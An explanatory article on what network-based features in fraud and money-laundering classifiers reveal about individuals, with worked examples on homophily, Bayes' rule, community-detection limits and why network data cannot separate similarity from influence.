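# What relational features in learned classifiers can and cannot reveal about individuals

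## Networks of people and the classifiers trained on them

A classifier is a computer model that learns to sort cases into classes from past cases whose class someone has already recorded. Banks, insurers, police forces and online services use classifiers to decide whom to look at more closely. Many of these models use not only a person's own record but also facts about the people around them, such as who shares their address or phone, who sends them money, and who was arrested with them. These inputs are called relational features. They often improve prediction, but it is harder to say what they reveal about the individual, because people who know each other resemble each other for several reasons, and a score can be the same whichever reason applies.

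Insurers use classifiers trained on networks of people to look for fraudulent claims, as *Social network analytics for supervised fraud detection in insurance* (Óskarsdóttir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) describes. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) scores Indian bank accounts for money laundering, partly by the addresses and payment partners they share. Police forces, including Chicago's, have scored people using joint arrests. Microsoft's account-security system, TITAN, described in *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024), passes reputation scores from known malicious email addresses, devices and web links to unknown ones nearby in the network. Its output feeds tools that can disable a user.

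### A graph of six people

Researchers store such data as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. Here each point is a person and each line is a tie, meaning a recorded connection. The people at the far end of someone's ties are that person's contacts. (The technical literature has node, edge and neighbour.)

In an example network of six customers of one bank, two customers have a tie if money has passed between them in the last month. The six ties are Ana–Ben, Ana–Cara, Ana–Dev, Ben–Eli, Cara–Dev and Dev–Fay.

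| Person | Contacts | Label | Incoming money sent on within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben, Cara, Dev | not flagged | 20% |
| Ben | Ana, Eli | flagged | 90% |
| Cara | Ana, Dev | not flagged | 10% |
| Dev | Ana, Cara, Fay | not flagged | 30% |
| Eli | Ben | flagged | 80% |
| Fay | Dev | not flagged | 20% |

The label is the outcome that the classifier learns to predict. Here it records whether investigators have marked the customer as a money mule, someone whose account passes on criminal funds. A "flagged" customer is one with the positive label. The label may be wrong, and a customer may be unflagged only because nobody has investigated them. At the insurer that Óskarsdóttir and colleagues studied, less than one per cent of claims a year go through a formal fraud investigation. In the calculations below, all six labels are assumed to be correct.

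The base rate, the share of the whole population that has the trait, is then two in six. Suppose a crude classifier marks anyone with a flagged contact, which is nearly the rule the insurer uses to pick claims for investigation. It marks Ben and Eli, who pay each other, and Ana, who has dealt with Ben. Ana is one of the four people who are not mules, so the false positive rate, the share of people without the trait whom the model flags, is 25%. Real systems face a much lower base rate and need a much lower false positive rate. In Ahmad and Deodhar's data, 2.6% of the accounts are confirmed mules, and their model finds nine in ten of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the other accounts.

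"False positive rate" can also mean the share of alerts that are false alarms. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (Eddin, Bono and colleagues, 2021) uses the term this way when it cites rates of 95 to 98% for the rule systems that banks ordinarily run. By this measure, the crude rule's rate on the six customers is 33%, not 25%, because the denominator is the number of alerts.

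### Turning ties into inputs

*Inductive Inference of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees on Graphs for Insurance Fraud Detection* (Vandervorst, Deprez and colleagues, 2025) sorts the relational features in use into simple graph statistics, guilt-by-association scores, random-walk features and features that a neural network learns. A reader can work out all of them for Ana by hand.

Counting flagged contacts is the easiest method. Ana has three contacts, one of whom is flagged, so her count is 1 and her share is one third. Eli and Fay are two steps away from her, connected through Ben and Dev respectively. Only Eli is flagged, so the share at that distance is one half. Calculating a share requires deciding whether to include people whom nobody has investigated. One garage in the insurer's network had 501 claims, of which investigators had labelled ten, six of them as fraudulent. Its share of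 fraudulent claims is 60% of those labelled but only about 1.2% of the total. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues divide by everyone, whether investigated or not.

The number of ties can be informative even when no one knows who is flagged. Eddin and colleagues started from a model that used only each account's own history and caught close to 80% of suspicious accounts while wrongly passing on 20% of the legitimate ones. Adding the number of payment partners, for the account and for its contacts, raised the share of suspicious accounts caught by 11.6 percentage points. Adding features that measure closeness to known illicit accounts instead raised it by 13.4 points, and adding both sets raised it by 15.5. The two sets therefore overlap heavily, and a good part of the gain from network features may have little to do with closeness to known illicit accounts.

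Their closeness features come from random walks. A walk from Ana moves to one of her contacts at random, then to one of that person's contacts, and so on, stopping if it reaches someone flagged. It reaches Ben, who is flagged, on the first step with probability 1/3. Within three steps, it can also reach him by Ana–Cara–Ana–Ben, with probability 1/18, or Ana–Dev–Ana–Ben, with probability 1/27, so the total probability is 23/54, or about 43%. Eddin and colleagues run 50 such walks from each account and record, among other things, the fraction that reach a flagged account.

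Personalised PageRank, a relative of the method that search engines used to rank web pages, runs the walk from the other end. The walker starts at a flagged person. At each step it follows a random tie with probability α, often 0.85, and otherwise jumps back to one of the flagged people. A person's score is the long-run share of time that the walker spends there:

$$\mathbf{r} = \alpha P^{\top}\mathbf{r} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s}$$

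Here **r** lists the scores, *P* holds the probabilities of moving from each person to each contact, and **s** puts half its weight on Ben and half on Eli. Solving the equation gives Ben 31.1%, Ana 21.2%, Eli 20.7%, Dev 13.4%, Cara 9.8% and Fay 3.8%. Ana, who has done nothing, outranks Eli, who is a mule, because she has three ties and he has one. *On the Potential of Network-Based Features for Fraud Detection* (2024) attributes the link between such scores and fraud to centrality in the network, but centrality also raises the scores of innocent people with many ties. The insurer's version of the algorithm reduces this effect by scaling down ties to people and firms that have many of them.

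A graph neural network dispenses with hand-made features. It represents each person by a list of numbers, at first just that person's own data, and repeatedly combines the list with those of the person's contacts. One round with averaging is

$$\mathbf{h}_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\!\left(\mathbf{W}^{(l)}\;\frac{\mathbf{h}_v^{(l)} + \sum_{u \in N(v)} \mathbf{h}_u^{(l)}}{1 + d_v}\right)$$

where **h** with subscript *v* is the list for person *v* after *l* rounds, *N(v)* is the set of *v*'s contacts, *d* is their number, **W** is a table of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. (The most basic version in Loveland, Heimann and colleagues (2023), *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks*, adds the lists up without dividing.) Leave out σ, set the weight to 1, and feed in the last column of the table. Ana's 20% becomes the average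 of 20, 90, 10 and 30, which is 37.5%. In a second round Eli's 80% reaches her too, because Ben's number already contains it.

Leaving out σ, the nonlinear step between rounds, is a more reasonable simplification than it may appear. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) reports that models without it match the full ones on standard benchmarks, and concludes that most of the measured performance there comes from averaging over contacts.

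That 37.5% does not depend on Ben's flag. His payment record alone raised Ana's number, so removing contacts' labels from a model's inputs does not stop it from scoring people by association. The average also mixes Ana's own conduct with Ben's, and the two can't be separated afterward. A popular design called GraphSAGE avoids this by keeping her own 20% separate from her contacts' average of 43.3% and learning during training how much weight to give each. Ahmad and Deodhar use three rounds of GraphSAGE.

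### Why contacts resemble each other

Five of the six ties join people with the same label. Had the ties fallen at random among the fifteen possible pairs, fewer than three would be expected to do so. Researchers measure this for one person by local homophily, the share of that person's contacts who have the same label. For a person *t* with label *y*, Loveland and colleagues write it, in effect, as

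$$h_t = \frac{|\{u \in N(t) : y_u = y_t\}|}{|N(t)|}$$

Ana's local homophily is 2/3, Ben's is 1/2, and everyone else's is 1.

The measure *h* is named after homophily, but other processes can produce the same value. Homophily is the tendency of ties to form between people who are already alike. It would explain the tie between Ben and Eli if both were forwarding stolen money before they met, and met because of it. If Eli was the only mule at first and then showed Ben how to earn a commission, the explanation is influence, a causal effect of one person's behaviour on a contact's later behaviour. The tie, the two flags and the value of *h* would be the same. Both men might instead have been short of money and answered the same job advertisement, one of the recruitment routes that Ahmad and Deodhar mention. Being short of money is here a latent trait, a lasting characteristic that the data do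 not record, and it could explain both the tie and the flags.

The way labels are assigned can also make connected accounts share a label. In the bank data that Eddin and colleagues used, the original labels belonged to transfers, and the researchers marked an account as suspicious on any day when it took part in a suspicious transfer. This rule marked the accounts on both sides of the transfer, so suspicious accounts came in connected pairs.

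Linked cases in real networks can also resemble each other less than those in a toy network. Óskarsdóttir and colleagues found that 0.269% of claims sharing a person or firm with a proven fraud were known frauds, compared with 0.154% of claims sharing one with a claim that investigators had cleared. Among claims one shared party further away, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.0894% and 0.0884%.

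### Causal diagrams

Statisticians keep these histories apart by drawing a second kind of graph, in which the points are quantities instead of people. An arrow from one quantity to another, such as smoking → gum disease, means that changing the first would change the second. The graph is called a directed acyclic graph because no chain of arrows may lead back to its start.

Two quantities can be correlated even when neither causes the other. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a study that repeatedly finds, in excellent data, that people with healthy gums own more bookshelves. Higher income and education lead people both to own more books and to see the dentist, so the diagram is bookshelves ← social position → gum disease. Social position is a common cause, and the misleading association it creates is called confounding. Comparing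 people of equal social position would remove the confounding, but only if the study had recorded social position.

Selecting people by a common effect can link causes that are otherwise unrelated. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study Data* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have an ear infection and 100 have a throat infection, independently, so 10 have both. Everyone with either infection goes to the clinic, which makes 190 patients. In the town, throat infections are equally common among people with and without ear infections. Among the patients, only 10 of the 100 with an ear infection also have a throat infection, while all 90 of the others do. The diagram is ear infection → clinic ← throat infection, with the clinic visit as the common effect.

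If Ana's traits and Ben's traits both affect whether they deal with each other, their tie is a common effect of those traits, and anyone who studies pairs of contacts has selected on it. A proof that ordinary network data cannot separate influence from homophily starts from this fact.

### Three questions behind one score

A bank employee who sees that Ana's score is high may take it as an answer to different questions. One is whether she will get the label. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, call this task prediction. It requires inputs, outputs and a measure of how well the inputs map onto the outputs, but no knowledge of causes. In an example from Bashir and colleagues, yellow fingertips predict gum disease reasonably well, though they don't cause it. Anyone can check the predictions by holding back some labelled accounts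 and counting how many the classifier labels correctly.

A prediction that Ana has an unrecorded trait, such as a willingness to launder money, cannot be checked against the data. At a hypothetical large bank, 10% of customers with a flagged contact are themselves flagged, compared with 5% of the others. Two different situations could produce these figures, even if investigators never make mistakes. In the first, 20% of customers with a flagged contact and 10% of the others launder money, and investigators examine half of each group. In the second, 20% of both groups launder money, but investigators examine half of those with a flagged contact and only a quarter of the rest. If the bank keeps the flags but no list of whom it examined, its files are the same in both cases, and so is the measured accuracy of any classifier trained on them. In the second case, however, customers are equally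 likely to launder money whether or not they have a flagged contact. That case is plausible, since the insurer sends claims to investigators partly because a known fraud is nearby in the network.

Sosa and Betancourt (2026), in *Statistics in the Age of AI*, give the general condition. Let *s* be a possible state of the world, *r(s)* the distribution of the data that it would generate, and *τ(s)* the quantity that one wants to know. The quantity is identifiable if

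$$r(s_1) = r(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \tau(s_1) = \tau(s_2)$$

for every pair of states that one has not ruled out. Where the condition fails, two states with different answers generate identical data. Any method then gives the same spread of results in both, and so it cannot home in on the right answer in each. More data of the same kind will not help, and neither will a larger model.

Hernán and colleagues use the term counterfactual prediction for questions such as whether Ana would behave differently if her contacts changed, and they warn against reading the answers off a predictive model. A previous hospital stay predicts death among heart patients, but that doesn't mean keeping them out of hospital would save lives. Suppose Ana starts to forward stolen money. Closing Ben's account sooner might have prevented this if she learned it from him, but would have made no difference if they both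 answered the same advertisement. Her score could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how the ties and the behaviour came about, or running an experiment. For example, a bank could close a randomly chosen half of its known mule accounts first and then watch the contacts of both halves. It would learn something about influence that it could not learn by retraining the classifier on another year of transfers.

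## How much a person's contacts reveal

If a bank only wants to predict who will be flagged, it needs the resemblance between contacts to be strong and lasting, but it does not need to know the cause. Under those conditions, a person's ties can be better evidence than anything in their own record, and ties are available even for people with hardly any record, such as a customer who opened an account last week.

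### Ten contacts and Bayes' rule

Suppose a bank has a million customers, 1% of them flagged. Each customer has exactly ten contacts, and on average 30% of a flagged customer's contacts are also flagged. This determines the average share of flagged contacts for unflagged customers, because each tie counts as a contact for both people. The 10,000 flagged customers have 100,000 contacts, 70,000 of them unflagged. Those 70,000 ties are also among the 9.9 million that unflagged customers have, so on average about 0.7% of an unflagged customer's contacts are flagged.

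Gil is a customer whose own label is hidden. Suppose, for now, that once Gil's label is given, his contacts' labels are independent of one another. If *k* of the ten are flagged, Bayes' rule gives the odds that Gil is flagged as

$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times\left(\frac{0.3}{0.00707}\right)^{k}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.99293}\right)^{10-k}$$

The odds start at 1 to 99. Each flagged contact multiplies them by about 42, and each unflagged contact multiplies them by about 0.705. The following table groups the million customers by their number of flagged contacts, with counts rounded to whole people.

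| Flagged contacts | Flagged customers | Unflagged customers | Probability of being flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 282 | 922,186 | 0.03% |
| Exactly one | 1,211 | 65,669 | 1.8% |
| Exactly two | 2,335 | 2,104 | 53% |
| Three or more | 6,172 | 40 | 99% |
| At least one | 9,718 | 67,814 | 12.5% |

With one flagged contact, Gil's probability is 1.8%, hardly above the base rate. That contact still multiplies his odds by 42, but his nine unflagged contacts each multiply them by 0.705, and their combined factor of 0.043 cancels nearly all of the increase. A flagged customer has three flagged contacts on average, so having only one is slightly unusual. A second flagged contact would replace a factor of 0.705 with one of 42, a sixtyfold change, and raise his probability to 53%.

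The 12.5% for "at least one" is an average over two groups. Most of these people have exactly one flagged contact and a probability of 1.8%, while the rest have more than one and a probability of 53% or higher. A bank that records only whether a customer has any flagged contact cannot tell the two groups apart. If investigators have examined one of Gil's contacts, picked at random, and found a mule, and nobody has looked at the other nine, the probability is 30%. "He has a flagged contact" can therefore mean 1.8%, 12.5% or 30%, depending on what the bank knows about his other contacts.

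The table is also strong evidence that relational features are useful. A rule that marks everyone with two or more flagged contacts uses no information about the customers themselves, yet it finds 85% of the flagged customers with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Four in five of the people it marks are flagged.

### Contacts who know each other

All of this depends on the independence assumption, but contacts often know each other. In the network of six customers, Ana's contacts Cara and Dev pay each other, so their clean records are not two independent pieces of evidence in her favour.

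Suppose Gil's two flagged contacts are a couple who always have the same label. Once the bank knows one label, the other adds no information, and Gil's probability falls from 53% to 2.5%. A much weaker link between the contacts also lowers the probability sharply. If the second contact copies the first's label one time in ten and is otherwise independent, Gil's probability is 8%.

A small dependence between contacts has a large effect because an unflagged customer would rarely have two flagged contacts by chance. If contacts are flagged independently, two given contacts of an unflagged customer are both flagged in about one in 20,000 cases. Occasional copying makes this 15 times as common, but for a flagged customer it only raises the chance from 9% to 11%. Two flagged contacts are therefore much weaker evidence about the customer when the contacts have some other reason to be flagged together.

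A score that multiplies or adds up evidence contact by contact will overcount when the contacts are tied to each other. A classifier trained on real customers does better on average, since it learns how often people with two flagged contacts are flagged themselves. But it will give the same score to a customer whose two flagged contacts are strangers and to one whose two flagged contacts are married to each other, unless one of its inputs describes the ties among contacts.

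### What researchers have inferred from ties

The 30% in the example is invented. In real networks, the resemblance between contacts depends heavily on the trait. Zheleva and Getoor (2009), in *To Join or Not to Join*, tested how well ties predict what users of social networks have chosen to hide. They hid a random half of the profiles of 9,179 users of the photo-sharing site Flickr and of the 1,598 first-year students of a small college on Facebook, then predicted the hidden entries from the visible ones. The table gives the share of correct predictions.

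| Prediction based on | Country (Flickr) | Gender (Facebook) | Political views (Facebook) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value overall | 27.7% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| Most common value among contacts | 28.4% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Which particular people the contacts are | 56.5% | 68.6% | 58.1% |
| Groups joined | 63.5% | 73.4% | 45.2% |

The most common country or gender among a user's contacts was almost useless for predicting the user's own, because the ties showed little homophily. Only 23.5% of the Flickr ties joined people from the same country, and 49.9% of the Facebook ties joined people of the same gender.

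The third row uses the same ties differently. The classifier gets one yes-or-no input for every person in the network, recording whether the user has a tie to that person, and it learns which ties go with which answers. It can learn that most people tied to one particular Flickr member live in Brazil, wherever that member lives. This worked far better for country and gender than going by the majority of a user's contacts, but it barely helped with politics. The groups that users joined often revealed even more. (For the Facebook students, the "groups" were favourite books, films and music.) When Zheleva and Getoor kept only groups whose members mostly came from the same country, they could still cover about half of the Flickr users with hidden profiles, and they got the country right for 84% of those they covered.

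Ties did better in a later, much larger study. Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, combined the ties among 1.1 million Google+ users with the apps, books and films those users had reviewed. Their method, much like personalised PageRank, spreads votes from the target user to others along ties and shared reviews, then passes each user's votes to that user's city, employer or subject of study. For 57% of test users, it named a city where they had lived, and this rose to over 90% for the half with the most confident predictions.

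That result used behaviour as well as ties, but Gong and Liu also tested methods that used only one of the two, and ties predicted better than reviews. The gains they report, averaged over city, employer and subject, imply that the combined method was right for about 43% of test users, the best method using only ties for 36%, the best using only reviews for 21%, and guessing by overall popularity for 7%. These percentages do not carry over to ordinary users. Gong and Liu picked five test users for each city, employer and subject, all with at least five reviews, and only 8% of the users in the data had listed one of the cities.

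The most quoted figure in this literature, 95%, needs careful interpretation. In *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017) concluded that 95% of the predictive accuracy achievable for a person can be reached from that person's contacts alone. They collected the public posts of 927 Twitter users and of the 15 accounts each user mentioned most. From repeated word sequences, they estimated how often an ideal algorithm could guess the user's next word. The estimate was about 53% using the user's own past posts, and the same using the posts of eight or nine contacts. They then extrapolated to an unlimited number of contacts and got 60.8% from contacts alone and 64.0% from contacts and the user's own past posts together. The 95% is the ratio of these two extrapolated estimates.

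These figures are upper bounds on how accurately a person's words can be predicted, and the study did not predict traits. Much of the 60.8% also comes from the English language and the day's news. When Bagrow and his co-authors replaced the contacts with unrelated users, or with random posts from the same hours, predictability levelled off at 51.2%. That is 80% of 64.0%, compared with the headline 95% for actual contacts, so the contacts add a real but fairly modest 15 percentage points.

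Contacts can also reveal information about people who are not on the network. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, replayed the growth of a defunct social networking site and found that its members' data and contact lists would have predicted the sexual orientation and relationship status of people outside it. The predictions improved faster when the site was growing and its members were more willing to share their contact lists.

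How much contacts reveal about a person who has left a network is less clear. In *Privacy Shadow*, Brugere and Berger-Wolf (2020) took the last known neighbours of users of the music site Last.fm and tried to predict each user's later tastes from what those neighbours went on to listen to. More than a quarter of users stayed predictable until the data ended, while about a quarter were never more predictable than an average user. But the study linked users with similar listening histories, whether or not they knew each other. The result is therefore about how long similar listeners stay similar, and it may not hold for friends.

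All of these methods need either the target's contacts to reveal something or some labels from the same network, but recent attacks need less. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, 2026) trains a graph neural network on one network where sensitive attributes are visible, then adapts it to a second network from which the publisher has removed them all. The adapted model infers several attributes at once, and Song and Palanisamy report that it stays effective when the two networks come from different populations and when the publisher has added formal privacy protections. They limit the attack to networks with homophily. Zheleva and Getoor's figures suggest this would exclude gender among the Facebook students, although gender was one of the easier attributes to infer there.

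### Friends of friends

Ties can reveal a person's gender even when people are no more likely to befriend their own gender. In *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, Altenburger and Ugander (2017) found that some people have mostly female friends and others mostly male friends, regardless of their own gender. They call this monophily, or "love of one". Because of it, a person's gender can be inferred from their friends' other friends.

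In an extreme case, half of all students have 80% female friends, the other half have 20%, and each half has equal numbers of women and men. A student's gender then doesn't help predict a friend's gender. But any two friends of the same student have the same gender with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If Maya is friends with someone whose other friends are nearly all women, she is probably a woman, whatever that friend's gender.

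Altenburger and Ugander measured monophily as the variation between people that is left over after chance. If members of a group have on average a share *h* of their friends inside the group, each individual's underlying share is allowed to vary around *h* with variance

$$\phi\,h\,(1-h)$$

and φ = 0 means that everyone has the same preference. In Facebook data from September 2005, φ was clearly above zero in all 97 co-educational colleges they examined. At Amherst College, where the sexes were equally numerous, women had 55% of their friendships with women and men had 51% with men, so homophily was slight. The estimate of φ was 0.04 for both. This corresponds to a standard deviation of about ten percentage points in people's preferences, and it means that two friends of the same student would match in gender only about 52% of the time. One friend of a friend is thus almost worthless as evidence.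 Students with a hundred friends have thousands of friends of friends, though, and over thousands of people a slight tilt becomes visible.

Across the colleges, a vote among friends of friends predicted gender considerably better than a vote among friends. Altenburger and Ugander then simulated networks in which they could switch each pattern on and off. Every method worked with homophily alone, but with monophily alone, voting among friends had no predictive power, while methods that used friends of friends did well. The method in the third row of Zheleva and Getoor's table belongs with the friends-of-friends methods because it learns what kind of people each possible friend tends to attract.

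Ties can therefore be informative even when local homophily is close to what chance would give. The same pattern could arise in fraud, where a recruiter who never moves money himself might have ties to thirty mules who have never dealt with each other. If the mules are flagged but the recruiter is not, none of the mules has a flagged contact, yet each has 29 flagged people two steps away. Inference from contacts of contacts is also harder to escape, because people choose their friends but have little say over whom else those friends befriend.

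### The kind of tie

A model's designers also decide what to count as a tie. *Uncovering Insurance Fraud Conspiracy with Network Learning* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) compares three kinds of tie for detecting the same fraud. The Chinese retailer Alibaba offers insurance that refunds the postage on returned goods. Organised groups abused it by getting discounted postage from friendly couriers and claiming the full price. The researchers built one graph from logins to shared devices, one from payments between accounts and one from friendships on the payment service Alipay, each with millions of accounts.

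Whether a fraudster's contacts tend to be fraudsters depends on the type of tie and the type of fraud. Liang and colleagues compared graphs that linked accounts by device, payment and friendship. In the device graph, fraudulent accounts clustered together. Two accounts on one phone may well belong to one person or one family. In the payment graph, groups of fraudsters did not stand out from ordinary customers. The friendship graph showed differences in how the two were organised, but Liang and colleagues judged the device graph the most suitable and built their system on it. Payments were much more useful to Eddin and colleagues, who were looking for money laundering, a crime that consists of payments.

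Another reason to use ties in fraud detection, given by Liang and colleagues, is that relations between people who work together change more slowly than individual habits. Fraudsters can easily change how many claims they make in a month, and a model trained on last year's habits becomes outdated.

The researchers compared three models by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged accounts that a model finds with the share of its alerts that are right. A model given 50 facts about each account, but no ties between accounts, scored 0.547. Adding a numerical summary of each account's position in the device graph lowered the score slightly to 0.535. A graph neural network scored 0.623. The gain evidently came from the records of neighbouring accounts, since the shape of the network alone did not help.

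The labels behind these scores came from an older rule-based system, so the scores measure agreement with the old rules, and a model that found fraud the rules had missed would score lower for it. More reassuring evidence comes from an insurance professional who examined 300 of the reported accounts each month and confirmed over 80%. The system also covered 44% more suspicious accounts than the rules had. Liang and colleagues give no such check for the model without ties, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement is due to ties. They also mention that the most valuable inputs came from shopping history. Someone who had spent a lot over the past year was very unlikely to be a fraudster.

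### A limit on what ties alone can reveal

Ties can follow group membership closely and still not reveal it. This has been proved for a simple random network in which each of *n* people is assigned to one of two groups by coin toss. Two people have a tie with probability *a*/*n* if they are in the same group and *b*/*n* if they are not. With *a* = 5 and *b* = 2, a person has on average 2.5 contacts in their own group and one in the other, so about 71% of ties are within a group.

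An analyst who sees every tie and no labels might expect to sort people at least roughly. Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2012), in *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model*, proved that in a large network this is impossible whenever

$$(a-b)^2 \le 2(a+b)$$

Here the left side is 9 and the right side is 14. Their theorem covers an even easier task, in which two people are picked at random and the analyst knows the whole network and the first person's group. As the network grows, the probability that the second person belongs to the same group still tends to one half. Below the threshold, nobody can even reliably tell such a network from one that has the same number of ties and no groups. Faster computers would not help. *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* (2016) points out that even an analyst who could calculate the exact probabilities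 would label people no better than chance.

The reason is that information fades with distance. A person's contact is in the same group as them 71% of the time, a contact's contact 59% of the time, and someone three steps away 54% of the time. The excess over 50% shrinks by a factor of 3/7 at each step. The number of people grows by a factor of 3.5 at each step, but averaging over more people reduces noise only in proportion to the square root of their number. The larger number of people makes up for the weaker information if 3.5 × (3/7)² is greater than 1, but it is 0.64, so people further away add noise faster than they add information.

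Above the threshold, an analyst can recover the groups better than chance. Mossel, Neeman and Sly proved this too, and Massoulié proved it separately, according to *Semi-Supervised Community Detection via Quasi-Stationary Distributions* (2024). If 71% of ties still stayed inside the groups but people had more than about 5.4 contacts on average instead of 3.5, the ties would begin to reveal the groups. The result depends on the two groups being equally large. With unequal groups, an analyst can sometimes beat random guessing below the threshold, according to *Efficient inference in stochastic block models with vertex labels* (2018). That matters for fraud, where flagged people are a small minority. Real networks also contain clusters and repeated contact that this model leaves out.

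Banks and insurers usually know some people's labels, which can make the rest easier to infer. Kanade, Mossel and Schramm (2014), in *Global and Local Information in Clustering Labeled Block Models*, showed that below the two-group threshold, known labels do not help if their share of the network shrinks towards zero as the network grows. This would happen if investigators labelled a thousand people regardless of the network's size. Above the threshold, a method that looks only at each person's surroundings in the network can beat chance with even a vanishing share of known labels, but not with none. Zhang, Moore and Zdeborová (2014), in *Phase transitions in semisupervised clustering of sparse networks*, found that with two groups the threshold disappears once investigators know any fixed share of the labels.

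The network with *a* = 5 and *b* = 2 shows how the two results fit together. Suppose an analyst knows the groups of a random 10% of people. About 30% of the others then have at least one labelled contact, and guessing that they belong to that contact's group is right 71% of the time. If the analyst guesses at random for everyone else, overall accuracy is about 56%. With 1% of labels known, the same method is right just under 51% of the time, and as the share of known labels approaches zero, its accuracy approaches 50%.

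At the other extreme, investigators might know the group of every person in the network except one. The best guess for that person is the group that most of their contacts belong to, which is right about 78% of the time. Some people's contacts are split evenly between the two groups, and about 3% of people have no contacts. Once the contacts' groups are known, the groups of people further away add no information, so 78% is the highest accuracy possible from ties in this network.

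## Why network data cannot separate similarity from influence

Closing Ben's account might have kept Ana out of trouble if she learned from him, but not if the two were already alike before they met. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proved that no amount of ordinary network data can distinguish these cases unless the analyst makes strong assumptions.

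### Six reasons to follow a friend off a bridge

Parents like to ask children whether they would jump off a bridge if their friend did. Shalizi and Thomas list six reasons why Ian might indeed follow his friend Joey:

1. Joey's example inspired him.
2. Joey infected him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling.
3. They became friends because both enjoy jumping off bridges.
4. They met through a thrill-seekers' club whose membership list is public.
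5. They met through a love of roller coasters, which comes from a thrill-seeking disposition that also makes them jump off bridges.
6. They are both on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, and it is collapsing.

Restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping if Ian copies him or has caught the parasite, but not in the other cases. An analyst with a list of friendships and a dated list of jumps sees only that Joey jumped before Ian.

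An analyst can account for some of these explanations by comparing people with the same history of jumping or the same club memberships. The roller-coaster case is harder because the disposition that brought the friends together also makes each of them jump, and no file contains it. Shalizi and Thomas call this latent homophily.

In Sosa and Betancourt's sense, the effect of Joey's jump on Ian's is identifiable if any two causal accounts that disagree about it would generate different data. The effect is parametrically identifiable if this holds only among accounts with a fixed, finite list of parameters, and nonparametrically identifiable if it holds without that restriction. Shalizi and Thomas rule out nonparametric identifiability.

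### The open path

The proof needs three premises. First, a trait of each person affects whether two people have a tie. Second, the same trait affects how each person behaves at least once during the period studied. Third, the data contain neither the trait nor anything that fully stands in for it.

Write *X* for the trait, *Y* for the behaviour and *A* for the tie. Even if Joey has no influence on Ian, the causal diagram contains this path:

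$$Y_{\text{Joey}}(t-1) \leftarrow X_{\text{Joey}} \rightarrow A \leftarrow X_{\text{Ian}} \rightarrow Y_{\text{Ian}}(t)$$

Joey's jump yesterday is a clue to his disposition. Because Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's disposition is a clue to Ian's, which is a clue to whether Ian will jump today. Their dispositions are correlated in a study of friends because the study, like the one of patients at the ear, nose and throat clinic, selects on a common effect, in this case friendship.

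Some invented numbers give an idea of the size. Suppose half of all people are thrill-seekers, who each have a 30% chance of jumping in any given year, and everyone else has a 5% chance. Suppose also that nobody influences anybody, and that 80% of friendships are between people of the same type. The table gives the probability that Ian jumps this year.

| What the analyst knows about Ian | Joey jumped last year | Joey did not |
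|---|---|---|
| Only that he is Joey's friend | 22.9% | 16.4% |
| He did not jump last year | 21.2% | 14.5% |
| He jumped last year | 28.4% | 25.8% |

For a random stranger, the figure would be 17.5% whatever Joey's record. Among friends, it differs by more than six percentage points depending on his record, which looks exactly like influence.

The lower rows show why controlling for earlier outcomes is a poor remedy. Ian's own record only partly reveals his type, so Joey's record still adds information about it. Among people who did not jump last year, the gap is slightly wider than before. Shalizi and Thomas consider the other obvious repairs. Controlling for recorded covariates, such as age or club membership, leaves the path open unless they carry all of the trait's effect on either ties or behaviour. Letting the ties or the traits change over time adds arrows to the diagram without removing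 the existing ones. Adding a person who is friends with Ian but not with Joey leaves the arrows between Ian, Joey and their tie unchanged.

Analysts of repeated data often give each person an intercept, a constant that absorbs whatever is permanently different about them. Clark (2026), in *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, explains why this also fails. An intercept accounts for permanent differences in level, but not for selection into the set of connected pairs, and a fixed trait can keep changing people's behaviour after the analyst has accounted for the intercept and the past.

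Assuming linear relations with independent noise does not separate homophily from influence either. The association that the path creates is then the product of three numbers: the link from Joey's trait to his behaviour, the correlation between friends' traits, and the link from Ian's trait to his behaviour. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the product is 0.10. An observed coefficient of 0.10 could therefore be all homophily, all influence with friends' traits uncorrelated, or some of each, because linearity determines how the two effects combine but not how large each one is. Shalizi and Thomas leave open whether a whole pattern of associations, as opposed to one coefficient, might narrow the range.

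### Two histories with the same records

An open path shows that an association can arise without influence. Unidentifiability is the stronger claim that two causal explanations with different amounts of influence can produce the same data. Shalizi and Thomas derive this from a general rule about causal diagrams, but a small example makes it easier to see.

A bank has 2,000 customers in 1,000 pairs, and each customer's only contact is the other member of the pair. Over two years the bank records who starts to forward stolen money, and when.

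| Members of the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both started in year one | 10 |
| One started in year one, the other in year two | 60 |
| One started in year one, the other never did | 120 |
| Neither ever started | 810 |

In one history, the pairs formed at random. Everyone had a 10% chance of starting in year one, which left 180 customers who had not started but whose contact had. In year two, a third of them were shown how to do it and started too.

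In the other history, nobody influenced anybody. Each customer started when their savings ran out, which happened in year one for 200 of them, in year two for 60, and never for the rest. Customers whose savings were running low had already met one another, perhaps through the same moneylender, and all 60 late starters had a tie to an early one. This history produces the same table as the first. If the bank had closed every guilty account at the end of year one, it would have prevented 60 new cases in the first history and none in the second.

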